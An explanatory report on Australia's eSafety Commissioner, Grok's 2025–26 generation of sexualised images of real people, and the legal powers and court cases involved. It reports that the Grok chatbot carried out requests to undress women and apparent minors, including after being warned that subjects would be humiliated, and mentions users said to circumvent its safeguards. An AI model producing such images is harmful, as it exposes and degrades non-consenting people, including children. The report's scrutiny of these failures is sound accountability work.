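# Australia's eSafety Commissioner and Grok's sexualised images of real people in 2026

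## How Grok produced the images and how X and xAI restricted it

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses. Most of the people were women, and some looked like children. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly on X, and within days regulators in several countries were asking questions. Australia's regulator, eSafety, is the office of the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, and enforces the Online Safety Act 2021. In January, eSafety said that reports about Grok had risen from almost none to several in a couple of weeks. The number was still small, but the office wrote to X about the chatbot's safeguards and later opened an investigation into Grok's maker.

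X Corp provides X. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which also owned X when the images appeared. xAI has since become a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Grok works inside X, but xAI also offers it through a separate website and app. Limits that the companies placed on Grok inside X often did not apply to the website or the app.

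eSafety's *FAQ about image-based abuse* defines image-based abuse as sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image of a person without their consent, including a faked or altered image. Under the short definition in eSafety's *What is image-based abuse?*, an image is intimate if it shows nudity, sexual activity, or a person without the religious or cultural clothing they would normally wear in public. eSafety uses the term child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) for material that sexually exploits children, whether photographed or generated with AI. Many of the sources on Grok instead use the term child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Correspondence that eSafety (2026) released under freedom of information law refers to letters about CSEM on X going back to August 2024.

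### From photograph to public reply

Any X user can address Grok by tagging its account in a post. To get an altered picture, a user replied to someone else's photo, tagged Grok and described the change in ordinary words. In response to that single request, Grok generated a new version of the photo and posted it as a reply in the same thread. The reply was public by default, so the person pictured and everyone following the conversation could see it. Users did not need the consent of the person pictured.

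In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Where a requester's profile picture showed a face, software classified it as male 83% of the time. Bouchaud concedes that this is a rough proxy, since only 30% of the pictures showed a face. In several cases, teenagers posted photos of themselves with a harmless request, and other users replied with sexual or degrading requests, which Grok also carried out.

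People had been asking Grok to undress others for months, but two events in December made these requests far more common. The first was the arrival of an "edit image" button, which let users modify pictures directly on X. Cyber Daily's *eSafety commissioner suggests action to be taken against Grok* (2026) dates the button to just before Christmas, while an account carried by Newswav dates it to 29 December. The second was a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini that Musk shared on 31 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, reported that the Grok account published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January.

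Grok's website and app had looser limits than its account on X. In August 2025 xAI had added a "spicy mode" to them that allowed adult content, including full nudity. It ran on Grok Imagine, an image and video generator that could depict sexual acts that the account on X did not. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that most of the content in some 2,000 user conversations with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity, and that some of it showed suspected minors. Output on the website and app was private unless a user shared it. This makes it much harder to count, so every large estimate of scale covers only what the Grok account posted on X.

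### How many images, and of whom

Bouchaud also collected about 20,000 images that the account had posted in the same eight days as the 50,000 mentions, without filtering for content, and used one of Google's Gemini models to describe each. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people presented as women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, in any kind of clothing. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 images of young, sometimes very young, women or girls in minimal attire.

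The New York Times analysed a larger set of 525,000 images from a later week, 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified images containing women, another flagged sexual content, and reporters checked a selection. From this, Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Multiplying Bouchaud's percentages gives about 43%. The two teams used different tools, dates and criteria, so the match may be partly luck, but it makes it unlikely that either figure is several times too high or too low.

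The most quoted estimate of sexualised Grok images that appear to show children is 23,000, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. CCDH used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample (65%) were sexualised, and that 101 of those, about 0.5% of the sample, appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives an estimate of about three million sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

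Some of the estimated 23,000 images may well be illegal, but CCDH's estimate does not show what share. Some later writers nonetheless treat it as a tally of illegal images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), for instance, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The estimate rests on 101 pictures, and if the sample was truly random, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition is a larger problem. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of a teenager in a bikini meets that definition, but whether it is legally CSEM depends on such things as pose and context, and CCDH was not applying the legal test. CCDH also judged age from appearance. AFP pointed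 out that CCDH did not say how many of the three million images lacked the subject's consent.

The sample does show that X was slow to remove sexualised images of children. On 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended, 29% of those in the sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British body that assesses reported images against the criminal law, did apply a legal test. It had been receiving reports of child abuse images made by Grok for days, but none had crossed the threshold of illegality, according to *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok* (Carroll, 2026). Its analysts then found sexualised and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users boasted of having made them with Grok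 Imagine. The IWF judged these images criminal under UK law and said they appeared to come from the tool. It called them clearly illegal, unlike anything it had found from the chatbot on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). The attribution to Grok rests partly on the forum users' claims, but the finding suggests that the gravest material came from Grok Imagine, a separate generator that none of the large counts measured.

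### What the companies changed

The first responses did not change Grok. On 28 December the Grok account had posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls, but the chatbot's apology did not commit anyone at xAI to act. In early January those responsible promised a fix. heise online's *X fails to intervene* reported that users could still generate such images a day later, at noon on 3 January. Musk wrote the same day that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. His warning blamed users, applied only to content that was already illegal, and promised punishment after publication, when the person in the photo had already been exposed. xAI answered press enquiries with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies."

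On 9 January (8 January according to the New York Times), X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still make the same kinds of image. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that non-subscribers could still edit images and digitally undress people, because the limit did not cover the "edit image" button or the separate app and website. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of the account's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. In its view, X had monetised the restriction and kept the capability.

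A broader limit followed on 14 January in the United States (15 January in Australia). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users including subscribers. AFP reported that X also announced a "geoblock" that would stop all Grok and X users from generating images of people in swimwear, underwear or similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal. Outside the Grok account, what users could generate therefore depended on where they were and how the company interpreted local law.

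AI Forensics found that on the account itself, the share of images showing minimal attire dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, so most of the fall came before X announced the block. The paywall, or safeguards that X had not yet made public, must explain at least part of the drop. Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement the account largely stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

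Grok's app and website were still generating photorealistic nudes of real people on 15 January, including for users in the United Kingdom, according to a timeline kept by Futurism (2026). Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with a series of requests after the new curbs. They found that its public account was much improved, but the chatbot still produced sexualised images, even after they warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated. If Grok refused requests by recognising a lack of consent, these should have been the easiest to refuse, because the reporters had stated the problem explicitly.

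By 19 March xAI had also limited Grok Imagine to subscribers on the website and the app. In April, after NBC reported that users were still creating sexual deepfakes, X's safety account replied that the company strictly prohibited them. Two months later, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) found explicit images and videos on Grok.com, and posts there depicted several celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The explicit files became unavailable after WIRED contacted the companies, and X removed links to Grok Imagine content for breaking its rules. The companies could take the material down quickly, but in these cases they did so only after reporters had found it. Even a strict filter on new requests does not remove images that are already on a company's servers and accessible through a link.

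### Who answers for the images

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user from South Carolina in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested the man in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleged that he had breached its terms of service by using Grok to turn non-sexual photographs into child sexual abuse material. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) described the case as one of the first that an AI company had brought against a user for generating explicit material. According to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), xAI said the man had engineered his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, and it sought damages and a permanent ban on his using its services. Musk had made the same argument on 3 January, and xAI now made it as a contract claim. By November the company had brought at least three such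 suits.

In March three people whose photographs a user had turned into child sexual abuse material filed a class action against xAI in California. They allege that xAI knowingly designed, marketed and profited from a generator able to make explicit images of real people, including children, and refused to adopt the preventive measures that every other major AI company used, according to *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026), a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms acting for them. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued on similar grounds in November, under consumer protection law. Virginia's attorney general said that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The state's complaint cites instructions that xAI had published for Grok, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily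 mean that someone is underage.

The company replied that the people who tried to make this material with Grok Imagine had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). That does not explain the images on X in December and January, because AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests had been enough to produce them. It may be truer of the explicit images of children made with Grok Imagine, which the company was describing, but the evidence will have to come from xAI's logs. How willingly xAI shares such records is disputed. Plaintiffs who joined the class action in July allege that it failed to give the authorities adequate information about a suspected perpetrator (Michigan Public, 2026). xAI does send reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house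 for child exploitation tips, but the centre has said that more than 90% of them lack the details needed to act on them.

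## Which Australian powers covered the images

The main Australian law covering the images was the Online Safety Act 2021. It let eSafety act against a particular image after someone complained about it, and enforce rules on how companies run their services.

### Complaints about single images

eSafety usually starts with a complaint notification, a message asking a platform to check an image against its own terms of service. The platform has no legal duty to respond. eSafety still prefers this route because informal requests generally bring faster removal, according to the enforcement policy in eSafety's *Log 204 Document Set* (2026).

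eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), a set of notes prepared for Senate hearings in February, gives figures for July to December 2025. The office received 3,843 reports of image-based abuse, 34% more than in the same months of 2024. Digitally altered intimate images accounted for 55 of them, against 25 a year earlier. eSafety sent 567 complaint notifications, and 75% led to removal. That rate covers image-based abuse of every kind, so it may not hold for altered images. Most of the failures involved pornography sites with hidden hosting or no contact point, which suggests that requests to a large platform such as X should succeed more often. The half-year also ended just as Grok's output was surging, so the 55 reports say little about Grok.

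In February 2026 the Full Federal Court ruled in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten*, a case about one such notification to X, but did not settle the legal basis of informal requests. Justice Horan was inclined to think that the commissioner may make requests that have no immediate legal consequences, and the other judges found it unnecessary to decide. After a tribunal decision in the same matter a year earlier, eSafety had already changed its template to make clearer that a platform need not act, and had begun to use formal notifications more.

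eSafety uses those formal notifications, called service provider notifications, to tell a platform that it is carrying material that meets the Act's threshold. It gave only eight for image-based abuse in the second half of 2025, and all eight led to removal. Its strongest tool for a single image is the removal notice, which covers intimate images shared without consent. The platform must take the image down within 24 hours, half the time allowed before the 2021 Act, according to eSafety's *Platforms and individuals face tougher rules over image-based abuse*. eSafety issues few of these notices. Platforms often remove the image at the informal stage, and more than half of the reports concern threats to share an image, which leave nothing to remove.

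Between 2 and 6 January 2026, eSafety received three image-based abuse complaints about Grok. Two of the images were no longer accessible when staff checked, although the complainants had supplied screenshots showing the prompts. The third was still online and was an intimate image. eSafety alerted X, and the image was removed. The process worked in that case, but only after Grok had posted the image publicly, and removing it did not prevent further requests.

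Many of the Grok pictures may not have qualified as intimate images, because eSafety's short definition does not mention swimwear. An adult whom Grok had depicted in a bikini could complain under the separate scheme for adult cyber abuse, but only 2% of complaints under that scheme met its threshold in the period the briefing covers. Under that threshold, an ordinary reasonable person would have to conclude that someone probably intended serious harm to a particular Australian adult, and regard the material as menacing, harassing or offensive.

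For images of children, eSafety can also issue removal notices against Class 1 material, which Australia's Classification Board has refused, or probably would refuse, to classify. The team that handles these complaints received 18 about Grok between 26 November and 15 January. None of the material it could assess met the Class 1 threshold, and the team had not seen any Grok image that did. The first reports to the Internet Watch Foundation had contained nothing criminal either. The eSafety team can assess only material that people report and that it can still open, so it would not see what a user made privately with Grok Imagine.

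### Duties on whole services

eSafety can act on a company's safeguards without waiting for a complaint about each picture. The industry codes and standards on Class 1 material require online services to limit the worst content. The codes took effect between September 2023 and March 2024 and the standards in December 2024, and a grace period for enforcement ended in June 2025. X, as a social network, comes under the Social Media Services Code. Grok's maker comes under the Designated Internet Services (DIS) Standard, which covers websites and apps. According to eSafety, both providers must have systems to detect, remove, disrupt and deter unlawful material, whether or not AI made it.

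The DIS Standard has particular duties for what it terms a "high impact generative AI" service. eSafety had enforced them once before the Grok images appeared. On 2 September 2025 it warned the provider of two nudify services that together drew about 100,000 views a month from Australia. The services could produce "young" as well as "adult" imagery and advertised that they could nudify "any girl". The warning itself, eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025), listed four failures:

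- The provider had no systems that effectively deterred and disrupted the generation of CSEM (section 22(2)).
- It had not prevented its AI features from producing CSEM (section 22(3)(a)).
- It could not automatically detect child sexual abuse material in its outputs and act on it (section 22(3)(g)).
- It had not given Australian users the required information about the eSafety Commissioner (section 26(2)).

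None of the four depends on a particular image. eSafety found the nudify provider in breach because it lacked safeguards, so a case against xAI was still possible even though eSafety's complaints team had found no Class 1 image from Grok. That case would be harder to prove, because the nudify provider advertised the abuse, while xAI has filters, terms of service that prohibit CSEM and a practice of reporting it to the American clearing house. eSafety would have to show that these measures were not effective enough, which requires knowing how they worked inside the company. eSafety opened an investigation of xAI under the standard in January 2026.

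Another set of rules, the Basic Online Safety Expectations, is broader but much weaker. The government expects services to proactively minimise unlawful or harmful activity, among other things, but eSafety cannot penalise a company for falling short. It can issue a transparency notice requiring the company to report what it does. The maximum penalty for failing to answer is A$825,000 per contravention, according to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), a later set of Senate notes prepared in April. Because the penalty is for failing to answer or answering inadequately, a company that truthfully describes poor safeguards has complied with the notice.

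### The gap for adults

Most of the people in the Grok images were women, and the duties on whole services largely did not apply to images of them. eSafety explained in its January notes that the codes and standards on unlawful material cover the generation and distribution of child sexual exploitation material, so it cannot use them against systemic image-based abuse of adults. It can request or order the removal of a particular picture of a woman. It has no equivalent of section 22 to require a generator to stop producing such pictures, so women who could use Australian law had to complain about each image separately.

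The Age-Restricted Material Codes deal with pornography and other material unsuitable for children. The codes for search engines, hosting services and internet carriage took effect on 27 December 2025, and those for social networks, websites, apps and AI services on 9 March 2026. A social network that allows pornography must check users' ages, and eSafety's notes give X as an example. The highest-risk AI services must check a user's age before they can generate explicit material. Lower-risk services must prevent their tools from generating it. The April notes describe this duty as stopping children from generating such material where the service does not check age. A generator can therefore comply by establishing that its user is an adult, without establishing that the person in the photo has agreed.

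After the September 2025 warning, three widely used nudify services withdrew from Australia. In May 2026, eSafety reported that they had returned under a new owner, with new safety measures that included mandatory age checks. That month the office acted under the new codes against another provider, based in Argentina, whose service had almost 40,000 Australian visits a month. CADE's *Australia orders AI nudify platform to strengthen child protection measures* reports that the provider had 14 days to add protections against access by children. Three more services left in June after similar demands, and by then seven of the most-used nudify services were either offline or complying, according to MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026). These measures probably make it harder for school students to fake nudes of their classmates, but an adult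 can still use a complying service to fake nudes of a woman he works with.

### Sanctions, and why eSafety cannot ban Grok

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, a public register, lists what the office can do when it considers that a company has breached a code or standard. It can:

- direct the company to comply
- issue a formal warning
- issue an infringement notice, which demands a fine without a court case
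- accept an enforceable undertaking, a promise that a court can enforce
- ask a court for an injunction or a civil penalty.

The register has examples from across that range, including the nudify warning, an undertaking the games company Roblox gave in August 2026, and the court case eSafety began against the messaging service Telegram in July.

According to eSafety's notes, a company that breaches a code faces a civil penalty only if it then disobeys a direction to comply. In the Telegram case, which concerned a standard, eSafety asked the court for penalties for the alleged breaches themselves. xAI is therefore more directly exposed to penalties under the DIS Standard than X Corp is under the Social Media Services Code.

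eSafety put the maximum civil penalty at A$49.5 million in September 2025 and again in April 2026. By 30 July 2026 it was A$54.6 million, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026). The rise probably reflects indexation. Australian statutes express fines in penalty units, and both sums equal 150,000 units if the unit's value rose from A$330 to A$364.

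eSafety has no power to ban a service. It can ask the Federal Court to prohibit one from being available to Australians, but only if the service has twice failed to comply with a civil penalty provision, such as a code or standard, and poses a significant community safety risk. A single proven breach by xAI, however serious, would not be enough.

App stores offer a quicker way to put pressure on a service. In August 2025 eSafety warned OmeTV, an app that connected strangers by video, for breaching the standard on messaging services. It then wrote to Apple and Google, which have their own duties under a code for app stores once eSafety has found a breach. Both removed the app, and its provider later suspended all access from Australia. The same approach could in principle work against Grok's app. It would be less useful against Grok inside X, because Apple and Google would have to remove the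 whole X app to block the chatbot.

### The 2026 Act

Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act on 25 November 2026, after the Labor government made a deal with the Greens. The Act mainly requires companies to keep their services safe, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that this duty takes effect in a year and replaces the online codes. The government's September exposure draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would end the standards at the same time. So the DIS Standard and its limits still apply to Grok until late 2027.

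Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported in early December that the new power over nudify services was already in effect, along with higher penalties for platforms that ignore removal notices. The commissioner can now order the removal or blocking of any app or website that is "predominantly designed or used" for making fake nudes. Under the September draft, the commissioner must be satisfied, on reasonable grounds, that an app or website "was designed for the predominant purpose" of generating fake nude material or "is being predominantly used" for it. The notice then goes to an app store or search engine, which has 24 hours to remove the app or the links to it.

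Grok would almost certainly fall outside the design test, because it answers questions, writes text and summarises posts, and xAI added its adult "spicy mode" to an existing product. The test based on use is a closer call, because the result depends on what one counts. About 53% of the images from Grok's account on X at the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire. If a quarter of requests to the account were for images, the minimum in Bouchaud's study, that is only about 13% of all requests. Counting images alone gives a majority, but most of those people were wearing underwear or a bikini. The fake-nude part of the draft did not define "fake nude material", and it would be a stretch to include swimwear. The draft also used the present tense, and by mid-January the share of minimal-attire images had fallen below 10%.

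Grok Imagine is a more plausible target, because it could produce full nudity and AI Forensics found mostly nudity or sexual activity in the conversations it examined. But those conversations may not be typical, and explicit images of invented people would presumably not count as fake nudes. Grok Imagine also shares an app and a website with the general chatbot. If eSafety has to assess the whole app, the chatbot's ordinary uses will lower the share of nudes. Only xAI has the records needed to calculate that share. The power suits a single-purpose nudify site much better than a general chatbot that is also used to make fake nudes, and a company could avoid it by offering the same function inside a larger product.

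The duty of care fits Grok better. The September draft expressly covered services that let users generate material with AI and share it on a social network. Its list of "seriously harmful material" named child sexual exploitation but not non-consensual sexual images of adults. Some of those images might count as material intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing a person, and the minister could add others by legislative instrument. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the House of Representatives amended the bill after its introduction, so the enacted list may differ. If the list is unchanged, the gap for adults could outlast the codes and standards that created it. According to So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, the Act is also meant to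 let people sue platforms whose design and operation harm them. This would give adults a remedy that does not depend on eSafety.

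## What eSafety demanded, and how X fought its rules in court

eSafety was already investigating X when the Grok images appeared. It had opened that investigation in October 2025 because its staff kept finding child sexual exploitation material on the platform, often advertised with common hashtags. X, for its part, had been suing eSafety since May 2025 over which set of rules it had to follow. The questions about Grok joined a dispute that was well under way.

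### The letter of 8 January

eSafety wrote to X on 8 January 2026 and asked for a response by 16 January. The letter is among papers that eSafety (2026) released under freedom of information law, and its first page concerns CSEM on X without mentioning Grok. eSafety told X that it had not found such material as easily on any other mainstream service. X had acted against bot accounts in October, which reduced the use of some hashtags, but advertisers were now using combinations of innocent-looking ones. People using X for ordinary purposes could therefore come across the material by accident. The letter accepts that X removes particular items when eSafety reports them, and argues that X's duties go further than that. eSafety blacked out the hashtags before releasing the letter, presumably so that nobody could use them to find the material.

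Inman Grant told Ofcom, the British regulator, that her office had put "some specific questions" to X about Grok. A colleague added that the office had raised both child sexual exploitation material and Grok in the context of X's obligations under the codes and standards. In its public warning of 9 January, eSafety said it had asked about the safeguards to prevent Grok's misuse. None of these accounts gives the wording of the questions or shows whether they covered images of adults.

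X acknowledged the letter the same day and said it would "revert". The released papers show no other reply from X, but eSafety blacked out some pages entirely, and those pages may include a fuller answer. eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), part of its notes for the February Senate hearings, records that the office had sought information from both X Corp and xAI, but not what either company supplied. When eSafety asked six platforms about footage of the Bondi Beach attack in December 2025, all six, including X, responded.

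Press reports in January said that complaints about Grok had doubled, while eSafety said in its own release that they had gone from almost none to several. Both can be true, since a rise from two to four is a doubling. eSafety's later figures were also small and included no earlier period for comparison, so the doubling cannot be checked.

Reports of digitally altered intimate images made with any tool allow a firmer comparison. eSafety's notes for the May Senate hearings, the first of which is *BOSE (Expectations)* (2026), record 100 such reports from July 2025 to March 2026, up from 35 in the same months a year earlier. Subtracting the half-year figures leaves 45 for January to March 2026, up from 10 in the same quarter of 2025. eSafety usually cannot tell which tool made an image, so Grok's share of the rise is unknown.

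eSafety also said in its January release that it would use removal notices where material met the legal thresholds. The May notes list none for image-based abuse in the nine months to March. The one Grok image that eSafety had found online and assessed as intimate was removed after an informal alert, and the account involved had already been suspended. Over the two years to June 2025, eSafety sent X 78 informal alerts about various kinds of abuse, and 66% led to the removal of at least some of the material, compared with 81% of the 1,214 alerts it sent to Meta, X's largest rival.

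Prime Minister Anthony Albanese condemned the use of Grok to make the images. In March the communications minister, Anika Wells, told parliament that the government's planned duty of care would help prevent AI-generated deepfakes. Neither statement changed what eSafety could do about Grok at the time.

### Two investigations

eSafety opened its investigation of xAI in mid-January, under the DIS Standard. Its replies to members of the public on 12 and 13 January mention only the letter to X, while the Senate notes cleared on 19 January describe an investigation in progress, so it probably began between those dates. eSafety said it had acted on reports that Grok may have been used to create CSEM, including reports from the Internet Watch Foundation. By May its notes also listed image-based abuse of adults among the reports that had prompted the investigation. The same notes repeat that the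 standard does not cover such abuse, so a finding against xAI would have to rest on material involving children.

The investigation of X is a separate case against a different company. It concerns how X detects, disrupts and deters CSEM and, according to the May notes, pro-terror material. eSafety opened the case before the Grok reports emerged, but said that they had "heightened" its concerns about X.

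eSafety described both investigations as pending in February and as ongoing on 5 May. It declined to discuss either in detail. Its list of meetings with companies between January and April includes Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok's owner, but not X or xAI. They may be absent because the meetings were meant to encourage compliance, while a different team runs investigations.

### Three years over one notice

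On 22 February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter a transparency notice with 31 questions about child sexual exploitation on the platform, with answers due on 29 March. Twitter merged into X Corp before the deadline. X Corp replied on the due date but left some questions unanswered and answered others only in part. eSafety pointed out the gaps, and X supplied further answers on 5 May, more than five weeks after the deadline.

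X did not pay an infringement notice of A$610,500, and eSafety went to court in December 2023. X argued that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to a company that no longer existed. It lost in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*. X then admitted the breach. On 21 May, in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), Justice Wheelahan approved an agreed penalty of A$650,000 and a A$100,000 contribution to eSafety's costs.

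The judge considered a penalty near the maximum of A$687,500 necessary so that it would not be "simply a cost of doing business". Yet the final penalty was only A$39,500 more than the notice X had declined to pay. With the costs added, three years of resistance cost X A$139,500 more than the original demand, excluding its own lawyers' fees. That gives a company of X's size little reason to settle early. The delay postponed the public finding that X had broken the law, but it did not keep the answers from eSafety, because X had supplied its further response within eleven weeks of the notice.

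A second dispute directly concerned Grok. According to the May notes, eSafety had given X a notice asking about Grok's safeguards against pro-terror material. X challenged the notice in the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider government decisions, and the tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety. The notice appears to be the March 2024 one in eSafety's list of legal proceedings. According to that list, X disputed whether the commissioner could ask questions at all, and whether she could frame them around a topic such as terrorism. The tribunal found that she could ask questions but had to frame them in terms of the Basic Online Safety Expectations. eSafety has not said whether it reissued the notice.

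When the images appeared, almost two years after that notice, eSafety had published no answers from X about how Grok's safeguards worked. It had also left Grok out of its October 2025 round of notices on generative AI, which went to four makers of companion chatbots. eSafety explained that it generally limits a round to four recipients because more would delay its review and reporting.

### Whether X could be two kinds of service

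X's lawsuit of May 2025 was about how its service should be classified under the Online Safety Act. The Act sorts many online services into three groups. A social media service has the "sole or primary purpose" of enabling online social interaction. A relevant electronic service lets people communicate by email, instant messaging or chat, or play online games together. A designated internet service is, broadly, any other website or app. X is a social network, but its users can also send each other private messages.

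Industry bodies drafted the Social Media Services (SMS) Code, which eSafety registered in June 2023. eSafety rejected their draft for messaging services and wrote the Relevant Electronic Services (RES) Standard itself. Under the codes, a service that fit two categories would follow only the rules closest to its predominant purpose, and eSafety's first draft of the standard had a similar test. eSafety dropped the test in May 2024. According to an internal email, the change would "stop forum shopping between the RES Standard and SMS Code", meaning that platforms could no longer choose the rules they preferred. Under the final version of the standard, a social network with messaging had to follow the standard and no longer had to follow the SMS Code.

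eSafety argued that nothing in the Act makes social media services and relevant electronic services mutually exclusive. The definition of a designated internet service expressly excludes the other two groups, but neither of the other definitions excludes the other. On this reading a network with a chat function is both things at once. eSafety also argued that the Act was meant to cope with new technology, and that X's approach would let companies select their own rules.

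X replied that each service belongs to one group only. It argued that messaging is one way people interact on a social network, so offering it does not turn the network into something else. Otherwise, X said, almost every social network would also be a messaging service, and the separate definition of social media would serve little purpose.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026), decided on 12 August, Justice Raper accepted X's argument. Her reasons run in three steps:

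- The wording of the Act points to a single category. The "sole or primary purpose" test settles where a service belongs when its functions overlap, and parliament knew in 2021 that Facebook and Instagram offered messaging.
- The structure of the Act depends on separate categories. The minister can set different safety expectations for each group, and eSafety conceded that in theory these could conflict. The Act says that a standard overrides an inconsistent code, but it has no rule for a conflict between two codes or two standards.
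- The purpose of the Act is to let each part of the industry draft its own code first. eSafety can write a standard only in limited circumstances. Applying one group's standard to a company already under another group's code would bypass that process.

She also rejected the complaint about companies choosing their own rules, because a court decides objectively which category a service fits.

The first step is the most open to dispute. A court can use a purpose test to decide whether something is a social media service, but the test does not prevent that service from also being a messaging service, and parliament did write an express exclusion into the third definition. Justice Raper thought the text was sufficient, but the lack of a rule for conflicts seems the stronger reason, since under eSafety's reading a company could have two sets of duties that it could not meet together.

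The court declared that the RES Standard does not apply to X Corp in providing X. X had also challenged the standard's validity, but the court did not decide that question. eSafety said in Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia's eSafety Commissioner* that the standard "remains valid and enforceable", that X must still follow the Social Media Services Code, and that it would consider its next steps. Parties normally have 28 days to appeal, and no appeal is known.

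### What the ruling means for X and for Grok

The ruling probably removed the original basis of the investigation of X. eSafety told Ofcom by email that the investigation concerned the "applicable industry standard" and that X was disputing in court whether it applied, which can only mean the RES Standard. eSafety can presumably continue under the Social Media Services Code, because it uses the same section of the Act to investigate breaches of codes and standards. But even if eSafety proves under the code that X's safeguards were inadequate in January 2026, it would have to issue a direction and show that X ignored it before a court could fine the company.

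eSafety's own guidance may complicate a case about that period. From December 2024 it had told social networks with messaging that the code no longer applied to them. X could cite that guidance in its defence, although it would be awkward for a company that had insisted all along that the code was the right instrument.

Justice Raper noted that eSafety could also write a standard for social media services if it found the existing code deficient, asked the industry to fix it and was still dissatisfied when the deadline passed. That would take time, and the new duty of care is due to replace the codes in late 2027.

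The judgment does not mention Grok, so its effect on the chatbot has to be inferred. If Grok's public account is simply a feature of X, the DIS Standard cannot apply to it, because the definition of a designated internet service excludes social media services. The Social Media Services Code would cover the account instead, and X Corp would be responsible. The DIS Standard should still apply to Grok's separate website and app, because xAI provides them and their main purpose is to let people use an AI model.

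eSafety could argue that Grok is a single xAI service however people reach it, but no court has considered the point. If that argument failed, the millions of images posted on X would fall outside the xAI investigation. The illegal images that the Internet Watch Foundation attributed to Grok Imagine would remain within it, and those are the more serious evidence under a standard that deals with the sexual exploitation of children.

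eSafety has published no outcome for either investigation. Its public list of enforcement actions, as it stood on 20 November 2026, named neither X nor xAI. eSafety withholds some names from that list, but none of the unnamed entries fits. The only one under the DIS Standard dates from September 2025, before the investigation of xAI began, and none is under the Social Media Services Code. The list covers only cases in which eSafety considers that a company has breached a code or standard, so it would not show an investigation that had closed without such a finding. The last clear statement that both were open is the one from 5 May.

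### Too weak or too strong

Some critics say eSafety does too much, and others say it does too little. On 11 January a member of the public urged the office to judge the problem by the volume of abusive material Grok was generating, not just by the number of complaints. They also asked it to consider pressing Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. eSafety replied two days later with standard text it had also sent to another enquirer, and the reply did not address the app stores. eSafety had pressed Apple and Google over the video chat app OmeTV, but only after finding that OmeTV had broken the rules, and it had made no such finding against xAI.

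eSafety's May notes include a prepared answer to the question "Are your enforcement powers ineffective?" The answer points to safety improvements that companies had made under pressure, and to a 2024 review of the Act that recommended stronger powers. For Grok the first point is weak, because eSafety has not identified any change by X or xAI as a result of its investigations. The second has more force, given the gap in the law for images of adults.

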